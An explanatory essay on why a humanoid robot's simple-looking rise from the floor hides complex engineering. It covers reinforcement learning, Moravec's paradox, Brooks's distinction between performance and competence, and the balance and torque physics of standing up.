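# Why simple-looking robot behaviour hides complex engineering, and how that misleads judgements of AI

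## The argument and the terms it uses

A humanoid robot has a trunk, two arms and two legs in roughly human proportions, and it will eventually fall over. Getting up again is one of the most ordinary things it can do. In *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to stand up from lying flat on its back, propped on a platform, leaning on a wall and lying on a slope. Their robot, a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, is 1.32 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms.

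The video shows the robot righting its trunk, gathering its legs underneath it and rising. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar project in which the same model of robot took about six seconds to rise. Live Science's *Watch this humanlike robot 'rise from the dead' with creepy speed* played up the eeriness of the motion, but also noted that getting up can seem second nature to people.

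The video leaves out most of what made the rise possible. Before the real robot moved, 4,096 simulated copies of it had practised in parallel. The researchers had written more than two dozen rules for scoring the attempts and chosen a weight for each rule. They had also found ways to stop the simulated robot from slamming into the ground and bouncing, which it tended to do when nothing restrained it. All this can be called hidden engineering, meaning the design, tuning, training and testing that a behaviour needs and that nobody can see by watching it.

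Some roboticists and technology writers argue that simple-looking robot behaviour hides complex engineering, and that this misleads people about how close AI is to doing what humans do. Readers need a few robotics terms to follow the argument.

### The parts of a robot that stands up

A robot bends only at its joints, each driven by a motor. A degree of freedom is one independent way the robot can move, and there is usually one per motorised joint. The G1 that Huang and colleagues used has 23: six in each leg, five in each arm and one at the waist. The robot must coordinate all of them to stand up.

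To do that, the robot needs to sense where its own limbs are, as people do when they touch their nose with their eyes shut. In a robot, this sense, called proprioception, covers joint positions, joint speeds and body orientation. The G1 gets the first two from encoders in its joints and the third from a motion sensor that registers tilt and rotation. Huang and colleagues gave their robot no camera images. It also lacked a whole-body sense of touch, which people use constantly when they get up. According to heise's *Boston Dynamics explains the peculiar getting-up of the humanoid Atlas robot*, the lack of such a sense partly explains why Atlas, a larger robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, rises with contortions that people at first took for a publicity stunt.

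Between the sensors and the motors sits the controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In the G1 this happens in two layers. Fifty times a second, the upper layer reads the sensors and gives every joint a target position. A much simpler routine, which runs 500 times a second on the real robot, then works out how hard each motor should turn:

torque = K<sub>p</sub> × (target position − current position) − K<sub>d</sub> × current speed

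The K<sub>p</sub> term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the K<sub>d</sub> term acts like a damper that keeps the joint from overshooting. Nearly everything interesting happens in the upper layer, which sets the targets.

Engineers can write that upper layer by hand. Unitree did so for the getting-up routine that comes with the G1, which steps through a fixed series of movements. The alternative is to train it, and a controller that comes out of training goes by the name of policy. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The policy starts out producing more or less random movements. After every step, a formula assigns the result a number, the reward: more for a raised head and an upright trunk, less for a jerky motion or a joint near its limit. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward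 over the whole attempt. Formally, it looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + …

where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 (Huang and colleagues used 0.99), so that rewards far in the future count a little less than immediate ones.

An untrained policy would wreck a real robot, and one robot could never practise enough, so training takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body would move and what it would bump into. No simulator reproduces the physics exactly. A policy that succeeds in simulation can fail on the hardware because the real floor is more slippery or the real motors are weaker. Roboticists call this difference between simulation and reality the simulation-to-reality gap. A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulator's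 physical properties during training (the mass of the trunk, the friction of the ground, the strength of the motors, the delay before a command takes effect) so that the policy has to tolerate errors in all of them.

Some robots in impressive videos use no such policy for the task shown, but are teleoperated, meaning that a person controls them from a distance. At a Tesla event in October 2024, the company's Optimus robots served drinks to guests, and the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) calls it "pretty clear" that human operators were steering them. Serving drinks, unlike standing up, also involves manipulation, the roboticists' word for grasping, moving and changing objects.

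### Four steps from a robot to a judgement about AI

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Acts that people do without effort look simple.
2. Making a robot do such an act takes a great deal of engineering that cannot be seen by watching the robot.
3. Viewers judge the robot as they would judge a person doing the same act.
4. So viewers misjudge how close AI is to human-level performance.

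Strictly speaking, only the first three are premises, and the fourth is the conclusion.

Andy Ruina, a mechanical engineer at Cornell University who has worked on walking robots since 1992, gave a version of premise 1 in Scientific American's *The Clumsy Quest to Perfect the Walking Robot*: "One has an intuition that if babies walk, it must be easy." This intuition conflicts with what roboticists call Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines, while some tasks that people find hard are easy for machines.

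Accounts from the people who make the videos support premise 2, the claim about hidden engineering. In *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi of Boston Dynamics discuss a clip of Atlas carrying a small fridge. They write that Atlas practised the move for "millions of hours" in simulation, and they credit hardware designers and repair technicians who work behind the scenes. *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, the company's account of an earlier video, describes two Atlas robots kept clean for demonstrations and two scarred ones that took most of the falls. A company has its own reasons to advertise how hard its engineers work, so these accounts are better evidence that hidden work exists than of how much there is.

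Premise 3 concerns the audience. The roboticist Rodney Brooks distinguishes performance, what a machine does on a given occasion, from competence, the range of situations in which it could do the same or related things. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that when people hear of a machine's performance, they assume it has the competence of a person who did the same thing. This inference works well for people, since someone who gets up off the floor can almost certainly also walk to the door and open it. But Huang and colleagues trained their policy to stand up and stay standing, and their paper does not demonstrate it working together with a system for walking or for handling objects.

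The conclusion refers to human-level performance, which means doing a stated range of tasks as well as people do. A claim of human-level performance is empty unless it specifies that range. Understanding AI reports that a robot at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human ever has. Robots are past human level on that one task, but the result doesn't show whether the same machine could carry a tray of glasses over the same distance.

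### Two errors that point in opposite directions

"Misjudge" in the conclusion covers two different mistakes.

A viewer who watches the G1 get up and is unimpressed has judged the task by how little effort it takes a healthy adult, and so underrates the achievement. The record of earlier robots might change the viewer's mind. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots run by the US defence department's research agency, 26 of 46 trials included a fall. He and colleagues point out that people had to step in after 25 of them.

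Another viewer watches the same clip and concludes that because the robot stands like a person, it can work like one. This viewer overrates the robot. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people "are not very good at judging progress in robotics", and he included himself. *ROOF* (2026) reports that a G1 robot stood up in every attempt on open, flat ground, but in 95 of 150 attempts when it started under a board, a table or some other obstacle. A person who can get up from an open floor can nearly always get out from under a table too, so a viewer who has seen the robot only on an open floor has no reason to suspect that it might not.

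Both viewers compare the robot with the human body. The unimpressed viewer does this to estimate how hard the act was, and the impressed viewer does it to guess what else the machine can do. One person can make both mistakes, for instance by dismissing a robot that stands up and then worrying about jobs after seeing one do a backflip.

Correcting one mistake may also encourage the other. Someone who learns how much work went into a six-second rise could conclude that the robot must be very capable. But if the engineers have to repeat most of that work for the next task, the amount of work is a sign of narrow competence. Its significance therefore depends on how much of it can be reused, and a video is a poor guide to that. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Boston Dynamics Taught Its Robots to Dance*, the interviewer said it was hard to tell from videos how long such things take and how representative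 they are, and the reply was that most of the control for Atlas already existed from earlier projects.

### Three meanings of "complex"

People who say that standing up is "really very complex" can mean at least three things.

People who call a robot behaviour complex can mean that the task is difficult. For a given body and floor, this difficulty is the same however clever or lucky the engineers are. He et al. name several sources of it, including that a robot getting up touches the ground with many parts of its body, while a walking robot uses only its feet.

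Or they can mean that the solution took a lot of effort to build. He and colleagues ran about five billion steps of simulation. The simulated robot discovered a way of getting up that took less than a second and was unsafe, so they had to find by trial how far to slow it down. Slowing it fourfold left the forces on the joints too high, slowing it tenfold made the training fail, and eightfold worked. Effort of this kind falls as tools improve, even though the task itself gets no easier. Those five billion steps ran on a single graphics card, and Rodriguez and colleagues want to be able to train and deploy a new Atlas behaviour in as little as a day. Computing time is also a poor measure of human labour, because it leaves out the weeks that people may spend on scoring rules that don't work.

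The third possibility is that the finished controller is large or intricate. But the policy of Huang and colleagues, which makes a robot stand up, is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. It has a few hundred thousand adjustable numbers, while large language models have billions. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with the same hidden layers to make a 64.5-kilogram humanoid walk, run, get up after a fall and carry on.

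"Hidden engineering" in this argument means the effort of building the robot. A safe's combination may be only six digits long, but a burglar can spend days finding it by trial and error, and nobody could tell from its length how long that took. Similarly, we can't infer from a small controller that standing up was easy to engineer, or from a long training run that the robot ended up with an elaborate mind.

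### How the steps could fail separately

The four steps need different kinds of evidence, and any of them could be wrong while others hold. The claim that effortless acts look simple might hold for most people but not for anyone who has nursed a stroke patient. The claim about hidden engineering is true of the robots described so far, but could become less true if training a new behaviour does come to take only a day.

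Premise 3 is a claim about psychology, and roboticists' remarks about their audiences are weak evidence for it. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) quotes the investor Stephanie Zhan on how hard it is for viewers to tell what is real in such videos, which do not show how the robot was trained or whether it works in an uncontrolled setting. Premise 3 makes the further claim that viewers who lack this information assume the robot has human competence. Testing that claim would require experiments on viewers.

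The premises are about robots but the conclusion is about AI, so the argument also assumes that viewers treat a robot's physical performance as a sample of what AI in general can do. Some viewers may instead form their opinion of AI from chatbots and never think about robots. Even if viewers do misjudge AI, that alone doesn't settle how far away human-level performance is, on any range of tasks, because someone can reason badly from a video of a robot standing up and still arrive at roughly the right date.

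## How people misjudge the task and the machine

AI researchers once made the mistake of judging how hard a task was by how much effort it took people. By the 1960s they had programs that solved algebra problems and played checkers, and many of them assumed that seeing and common sense would soon follow. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Rodney Brooks later said that the early researchers had equated intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. They didn't think it took intelligence to tell a coffee cup from a chair or walk to the living room, because a child of four or five could do both.

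In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it had turned out to be comparatively easy to bring computers up to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This original statement of Moravec's paradox compares a few named skills and is much narrower than the slogan that grew out of it.

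### Why people underrate what they do easily

Marvin Minsky, another of the founders of AI, thought the reason lay in what people notice about their own minds. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," he wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He added that we are more aware of simple processes that work badly than of complex ones that work flawlessly. Healthy adults getting up from the floor do not notice deciding where to put a hand or when to shift their weight until a knee hurts. Anyone who judges how hard an act is by what they notice themselves doing will overlook most of the work involved.

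Even people who pay close attention may be unable to describe how they do a task. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this know-how tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how its features are arranged. The economist David Autor applied the idea to automation in 2014, arguing that programmers cannot write down rules that nobody can state.

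Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to explain to the G1 how to get up. But somebody still has to define a good rise in numbers. The simulated G1 tended to slam into the ground and bounce while getting up. Any adult knows not to do this, but hardly anyone would think to mention it.

Adults have also forgotten how they learned to walk. Andy Ruina's remark that walking must be easy if babies can do it leaves out how much babies practise. Karen Adolph and colleagues recorded infants during free play for *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012). Those between 12 and 19 months old averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. Six hours of play at that rate would come to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls. The infants fell less as they gained experience, but as adults they will remember none of this practice.

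### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec offered an evolutionary explanation, missing from Minsky and Polanyi, for why walking is easy and long division is hard. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has kept whatever made them better at it. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain encode "a billion years of experience" of the world. Skills refined for that long are fast and need no conscious attention, so they feel effortless. He estimated that abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Selection has hardly begun to improve it, so people do it slowly, consciously and with many mistakes.

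If that's right, the effort people feel reflects how badly the brain suits a task, and is a poor guide to how much computation the task needs. Engineers find it harder to match people at walking, which evolution refined over a billion years, than at arithmetic, which the brain never evolved to do.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks a skill's evolutionary age is an important but inadequate explanation for why it is hard to copy. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds that getting better at the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. An animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly, whereas an animal that sees or moves a little better than its rivals benefits at once.

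He also changes the account of what evolution produced. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which he puts at 400 megabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and storing even one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't contain the settings of an adult brain, but it has room for the brain's general layout, its learning rules and some basic instincts. On this view, evolution mostly refined the ability to learn to walk, and a toddler still has to practise. The closest counterpart in robotics to evolution's work is engineers designing the training, choosing the scoring rules and deciding what the simulator should vary, and the robot's practice in the simulator corresponds most closely to the toddler's.

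The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the evolutionary argument "highly dubious" in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026. He mainly disputes its claim that reasoning is easy. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well in closed domains, where somebody had specified all the rules, but went wrong in the real world. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which people who invoke the paradox usually consider hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could acquire without the older abilities underneath it.

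Moravec would have agreed with some of this, since he thought that human reasoning works only because unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it. He and Narayanan disagree about whether a machine can reason without that support. AI's recent success in mathematics is compatible with both views. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, point to recent AI breakthroughs on long-standing open problems as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled researchers. Those systems did not learn to walk first, which seems to favour Moravec. But Narayanan also suggests that AI gets good at reasoning where it can check its answers quickly and easily, as in chess, and mathematical proofs can be checked too. Legal argument would be a better test, because there is no quick way to mark millions of legal arguments right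 or wrong.

### Does it predict anything?

Explaining why walking was hard to build is a weak test of the evolutionary account, because decades of attempts had already shown that it was hard. We would have more reason to trust the account if we could use it to predict which tasks will remain hard for machines.

Computer vision is Narayanan's main counterexample. People stopped citing it as a classic case of the paradox around 2012, because deep learning had sharply improved computers' ability to recognise objects. The scientific ideas behind deep learning had largely existed since the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. What had been missing was the use of graphics processors to run it, which nobody could have worked out from how long ago eyesight evolved.

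A defender of Moravec's paradox can reply that it got the order right. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline every cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. Moravec would have expected multiplication to come first, and it did by about sixty years. On this evidence, the paradox has some value for predicting the order in which computers will master tasks, but none for predicting when they will do so.

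Views about which jobs are hardest to automate can also change with hindsight. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker took a similar lesson from AI research. He concluded that the new machines threatened the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, cooks and receptionists were safe for the time being. Erdil, writing after chatbots had become fluent, says that language evolved recently and that it is no surprise chatbots arrived before autonomous robots. By his account, much of a receptionist's job would belong in the threatened group, because receptionists spend much of their day talking.

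To his credit, Erdil also makes predictions. He argues that people end up nearly equal at skills that evolution has selected for heavily. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's for genetic reasons, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. His rule of thumb is that the wider the gap between the typical person and the best people who have trained for the same length of time, the sooner AI should take over the task. In December 2024 he therefore expected early automation of software engineering, writing, composing, parts of senior management, and the reasoning parts of mathematics and research. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later.

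The forecast for mathematics looks good so far, but surgery shows a weakness in the rule. If the best surgeons are much better than the typical one, the rule predicts that surgery will be automated soon, even though the dexterity it requires suggests automation will come late. Erdil calls his picture speculative and treats the gap between the best and typical performers as one signal among many.

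The rule gives premise 1 a second explanation, which doesn't depend on what people notice about their own minds. Erdil thinks people judge a skill's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Chess looks harder than getting up off the floor because grandmasters are far better at chess than most people, while nobody is that far ahead at getting up.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used these ideas to score some 19,000 work tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. AI models rated each task on four features: how much people's performance on it varies, how much tacit knowledge it takes, how much data exists to train on, and how far the brain's methods are ahead of artificial ones. Management, scientific and technical jobs scored as most open to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as least. The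 scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index in which GPT-4 and human raters judged which tasks GPT-4 could speed up. This agreement gives some support to the rating method, but it can't show that either index is right about the future. Schaal's data also separate Polanyi's idea from Moravec's, because tacit knowledge rises with wages and so isn't peculiar to the bodily skills that everyone shares.

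Moravec's paradox is too coarse to distinguish between robots' physical skills. Running and picking things up are both ancient skills that small children have, and both count as "perception and mobility". Yet a robot has already outrun the fastest human sprinter, while Karol Hausman told Understanding AI that picking up a Coke can "turns out to be very, very difficult". An engineer in 1988 could not have predicted from Moravec's account which skill robots would acquire first.

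### Which tasks get compared

Anyone who wants to test the paradox has to decide which tasks to include, and Narayanan's most damaging objection is that researchers have never done so fairly. Tasks can be easy or hard for people, and easy or hard for computers, which makes four combinations. These are his examples:

| | Easy for computers | Hard for computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Telling how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
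| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking future hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers deal every day with tasks that are easy for both people and computers (top left), and nobody writes papers about them. Tasks that are hard for both (bottom right) get little serious attention because there is hardly any progress to report. The interesting tasks are in the other two boxes, where people and computers differ. Football is interesting because people show that it can be done, and web search is interesting because it is so useful.

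Suppose there were 100 tasks in each of the four boxes. Half of the tasks that are hard for people would be easy for computers, and so would half of the tasks that are easy for people, so the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for computers would be 0. If we left out the tasks that are easy for both and those that are hard for both, each of the remaining 200 would be easy for one and hard for the other. The correlation would then be −1, although what computers can do would not have changed.

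Narayanan shows that a list of famous examples can't establish a negative correlation, but he doesn't count real tasks either, so he hasn't shown that the correlation is zero. A short online post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes a related point in its title. The availability heuristic is people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The post is presented as a quick thought, with the caveat that it may be arguing against a position nobody holds.

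Some people do seem to treat Moravec's observation as a rule about tasks in general. At a Fortune conference, the investor Stephanie Zhan paraphrased it as "What looks hard is easy, but what looks easy is really hard." Her version disagrees with the original in places. A backflip looks hard, so by her version it should be easy for a robot, but it also requires mobility, which Moravec said computers were bad at.

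Two recent sets of measurements offer better evidence on this question than examples do, although neither involves a robot. Wang and colleagues gave 100 puzzles, 20 of each of five kinds, to people recruited online and to three AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both the people and the models could solve the puzzles reliably, so the researchers measured difficulty by effort, using the time people took to reach correct answers and the amount of reasoning text the models produced to reach valid ones.

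Within a single kind of puzzle, the same puzzles tended to be hard for people and models. The correlations averaged between 0.59 and 0.72 depending on the model, about as high as those between one model and another. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles, where the solver has to make 24 from four numbers, were the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest kind for the models and easier than average for people.

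So something like Moravec's paradox does appear in these data, but only when different kinds of puzzle are compared, and it depends heavily on arithmetic and mazes. With other kinds of puzzle, the pooled figure might have been quite different, as one would expect from Narayanan's objection. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that seconds of human time and units of machine text may not measure difficulty in the same way.

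*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer, sorted its tasks by how long a person would probably need. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the agents, meaning that five models averaged a score below 0.3 out of 1. The share fell to 57.4% for medium tasks and 44.4% for those under half an hour. Tasks that were hard for people therefore tended to be hard for the agents too, which contradicts the slogan that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. The slogan fits the easy tasks better, since only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for the agents, with an average score above 0.7. *OSWorld 2.0* explains that even short tasks require perception and interaction with the screen. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and different ones would change the percentages.

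Premise 1 still holds, because it requires only that people underrate some acts they do without effort, and that standing up is one of them. Unlike the slogan, it doesn't depend on whether the pattern holds for tasks in general. That question does matter to someone who has learned the slogan and now expects robots to stay clumsy. Narayanan calls that expectation "false comfort", since a breakthrough could come in robotics as it did in vision.

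### Taking a performance for a competence

A viewer could know exactly how hard it is to make a robot stand up and still be wrong about what else the robot can do. This is the mistake in premise 3, and Brooks has been describing it for more than a decade. His main example in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) was chess. Laptop programs had long played better than any human, but he argued that they were nowhere near human competence at chess. They could not explain what made a type of move good, or teach the game except by serving as an opponent, while a person who plays at that level can nearly always do both.

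Two years later, in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he started from the way people judge one another. If a stranger in a foreign city gives confident, sensible directions, it is reasonable to ask them how to pay on the bus too. Similarly, a person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can presumably also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, whether it is good to eat and whether a three-month-old could join in. The image-labelling software of the time could produce the caption but could not answer any of those questions.

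Brooks said that "human-style generalizations do not apply" to such systems. This is because people and machines acquire abilities differently. A person learns to recognise a game of Frisbee through everyday life, which also teaches them the answers to the other questions. The labelling software learned from labelled photographs, which required only that it connect patterns of pixels with words.

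The same point can be put in terms of probability. Let A be the act that someone has watched and B some other act. The viewer wants to know

P(B | A, machine)

which is the probability that a machine can do B given that it has done A. A lifetime among people has taught the viewer a different number,

P(B | A, person)

and the mistake is to use the second in place of the first. For people it is often close to 1. For machines it depends on what the engineers trained the machine to do, and it can be anything. Take getting up from an open floor as A and getting up from under a table or some other obstacle as B. For a healthy adult the probability is nearly 1. For the G1 in the *ROOF* trials it was about 0.63.

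Unlike most viewers, an engineer who built the robot knows which floors, postures and obstacles the training covered. Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who understood light as well as anyone in his day. Newton would see the screen glow in a dark chapel, but he would not know that the phone needs recharging and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Even a very clever person cannot tell where a device's abilities stop without some understanding of how it works, so hidden engineering obscures a machine's limits as well as making its actions look simple.

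Language makes these misjudgements worse. Minsky called words with many meanings "suitcase words", and Brooks's favourite example is "learning". Learning to use chopsticks is nothing like learning your way around a city, and neither is much like what happens to a robot's policy in a simulator. But when people read in a headline that a robot has learned to stand up, they think of a child, who will soon walk and then talk. Brooks partly blames researchers, and blames their institutions' press offices more, for being eager to claim progress on everything a word covers when the research has dealt with only one of its meanings.

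The comparison with people also leaves out the help that a machine gets. In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brooks recalled that when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played one of the world's best Go players, it had 200 engineers supporting it, while its opponent had a cup of coffee. He gave the figure in conversation, so it may be imprecise.

A current chatbot that accepts images will answer all of Brooks's Frisbee questions and discuss a chess opening too, which weakens his case in one respect. In 2015 he listed things that image software could not do, such as finding the baby in the picture, and said that nobody knew how long fixing them would take or whether the whole approach was a dead end. Fixing them took only a few years. His distinction shows that performance doesn't prove competence, but it can't be used to predict how long a machine will take to become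 competent.

Inferring from people to machines remains unsafe even for systems that can talk, as the puzzle study by Wang and colleagues illustrates. Each puzzle had between three and eight correct solutions. The researchers also recorded which ones solvers chose and scored the variety from 0, when a solver always gives the same solution, to 1, when all the valid solutions come up equally often. People averaged 0.82, and the three models between 0.29 and 0.48. On Sudoku puzzles GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.02, so it gave the same answer practically every time.

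Part of that difference may arise because the human figure pools many people, while each model's figure comes from asking one system repeatedly. A second result is harder to explain this way. When the researchers presented a puzzle as its mirror image, which leaves the set of solutions unchanged, the models' choices shifted a great deal, while people's hardly changed. The models still answered correctly, but correct answers alone did not justify concluding that they were working through the puzzles as a person would.

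Judging machines by human standards can also make them look less capable than they are. Erdil says that many language models can read 50,000 words in about ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy. Nobody would guess this from watching an equally eloquent person. So premise 3 alone doesn't determine whether viewers will be too impressed or not impressed enough.

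### Whether a human shape makes it worse

People over-generalised even from chess programs, which have no face or legs. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University and co-founder of Agility Robotics, thinks that a human-shaped body adds to the problem. He told Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that when people see a humanoid robot dance, they "automatically extrapolate" and assume that it can do whatever a person who can dance could do. According to the article, a robot arm that performs a dance move may just seem "cool", while a humanoid that performs the same move can prompt more misleading assumptions.

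Hurst also said that many start-ups "prey on" this tendency when they raise money. He has spent years watching people react to robots, so he is well placed to notice, but he also co-founded a robotics company and may well be competing with some of those start-ups for investors.

The evidence for premise 3 is thin here. Hurst was giving his professional opinion, and Brooks told Econlib that he thought people had seen the image software's captions and credited it with the competence of a person. Neither cited an experiment. Agreement among experienced roboticists about their audiences is some evidence, but they hear mostly from people excited enough to talk to a roboticist, and those may be the people who extrapolate most.

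Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, found that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot when it makes errors, especially if the robot is an expressive conversation partner. This may be because an expressive robot raises expectations, so its errors are more disappointing. But suspicion is not an estimate of ability, and people might just as well find an expressive robot's errors creepier without ever having thought the robot more capable.

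To test Hurst's claim, researchers could show one group of viewers a robot arm performing a dance move and another group a humanoid performing the same move, then ask both groups what else the machine could do. Viewers would be right to rate the humanoid as more likely to climb stairs than an arm bolted to a table, because it has legs. The researchers would therefore need to ask about abilities that don't depend on the body, such as spotting that a glass is cracked or remembering an instruction from an hour ago. If viewers rated the humanoid higher on those too, they would be misjudging it because of its shape.

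## What getting up from the floor demands of a robot

Some of the difficulty in a robot's six-second rise from the floor is physical, so engineers face it whether they write the controller by hand or train it. The robot has to lift its own weight and stay balanced while the parts of its body touching the floor keep changing. Its motors have to be strong enough for every posture on the way up.

### Balance on a changing base

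To analyse balance, engineers can treat a body's whole weight as acting at a single point, the centre of mass, which is around the hips in a standing humanoid. The floor pushes back wherever the robot touches it. The support area is the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around all the points of contact. A robot at rest on level ground stays put as long as its centre of mass is above this area, and otherwise tips over.

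A robot lying on its back has a support area nearly as large as its body, but once it stands, the area covers only its feet and the gap between them. Suppose the lying robot's centre of mass is 0.1 metres above the floor and 0.2 metres from the nearest edge of the support area. It would have to be tilted by 63 degrees to tip over that edge. If the standing robot's centre of mass is 0.7 metres up and 0.1 metres from the edge, 8 degrees is enough. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues say they expected two-legged robots to struggle in that contest for much the same reason, since these robots usually carry their weight higher above a smaller base than robots on wheels or four legs.

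A robot getting up from the floor might rest on its back, then on its hands and seat, then on its knees, and finally on its feet alone. Whenever a part leaves the floor, the area supporting the robot shrinks at once, so the robot must first shift its weight over the parts that will stay on the floor. A person moving from sitting on the floor to a squat does the same, usually without noticing, by leaning forward until their weight is over their feet.

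Changing contacts also disrupt the calculations inside some controllers. Atkeson and colleagues used a controller that repeatedly solved equations for the forces on the robot. In an early version, the number of unknowns changed whenever a contact appeared or disappeared, so the commands to the joints changed abruptly and could make the robot shake. The team fixed this by keeping every possible contact in the equations at all times and fading its force in or out over a short period.

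An extra handhold can help a robot balance while making the control problem harder. Atkeson and colleagues found it "startling" that no robot in the contest's finals used a stair railing, a wall or a door frame to steady itself, as a person would. One team ignored the handrail because its robot had faulty force sensors in the wrists and a lot of friction in the arms.

### What the joints have to carry

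A balanced robot will still collapse if its joints can't hold it up. The turning effect that a motor has to supply at a joint is its torque, measured in newton-metres. When the robot is holding still, the torque needed is

torque = mass × g × lever arm

where the mass is whatever the joint has to hold up, g is the strength of gravity (9.8 newtons per kilogram) and the lever arm is the horizontal distance from the joint to the centre of that mass.

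If a squatting robot has 30 kilograms of its mass above the knees, centred 0.2 metres behind them, that mass weighs about 294 newtons and produces a torque of about 59 newton-metres at the knees. Two legs share the load, so each knee needs about 29 newton-metres.

In a squat, the robot's knees stick out in front of its feet, but its weight has to stay above the feet, so it can't eliminate the lever arm at the knees by moving its weight forward. As the legs straighten, the knees move back under the body and the torque on them falls towards zero. The torque is therefore greatest just after the robot leaves the floor.

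The G1's leg motors have a torque limit of 83 newton-metres and its arm motors 25, according to He and colleagues. The 29 newton-metres in the illustration would use about a third of a leg motor's capacity but exceed an arm motor's limit. An electric motor also heats up while it holds a load, even if nothing moves, and the heat grows roughly with the square of the torque. During the DARPA contest, the forearm motors on Atkeson and colleagues' Atlas robot overheated and shut down automatically.

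Getting up takes little energy by comparison. Raising 35 kilograms by 0.6 metres takes about 206 joules, an average of 34 watts over six seconds, before any losses in the motors. A robot with plenty of power for the whole rise can still fail because one joint is too weak for one of the postures it passes through.

A heavier robot needs more torque to get up, because the torque grows with mass times lever arm. According to heise, the current Atlas weighs nearly 90 kilograms, about 2.6 times as much as the G1. With the same lever arm, each knee in the illustration would need about 76 newton-metres. But a heavier robot usually has longer limbs too. Scaling the G1 up evenly to 90 kilograms would multiply every length by 1.37 and the torque at each knee by about 3.5, to 104 newton-metres.

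Atlas has its own design, and its makers can fit larger motors, but this only partly solves the problem because a motor's torque grows roughly with its volume. A G1 enlarged in proportion, motors included, would have about 2.6 times the torque but need 3.5 times. It would also have to absorb 3.5 times the energy when it fell, because that energy grows with mass times height.

### Using momentum

A moving robot can pass through positions that it could not hold if it stopped. People do the same when they rock forward to get out of a low sofa. As they leave the seat, their weight is still behind their feet, but they are moving forward fast enough to bring it over their feet before they fall back.

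Engineers can estimate whether it will arrive by using the capture point, the spot on the floor where the robot would have to support itself in order to come to rest. In a simplified model, in which the centre of mass stays at a constant height h,

capture point = x + v × √(h / g)

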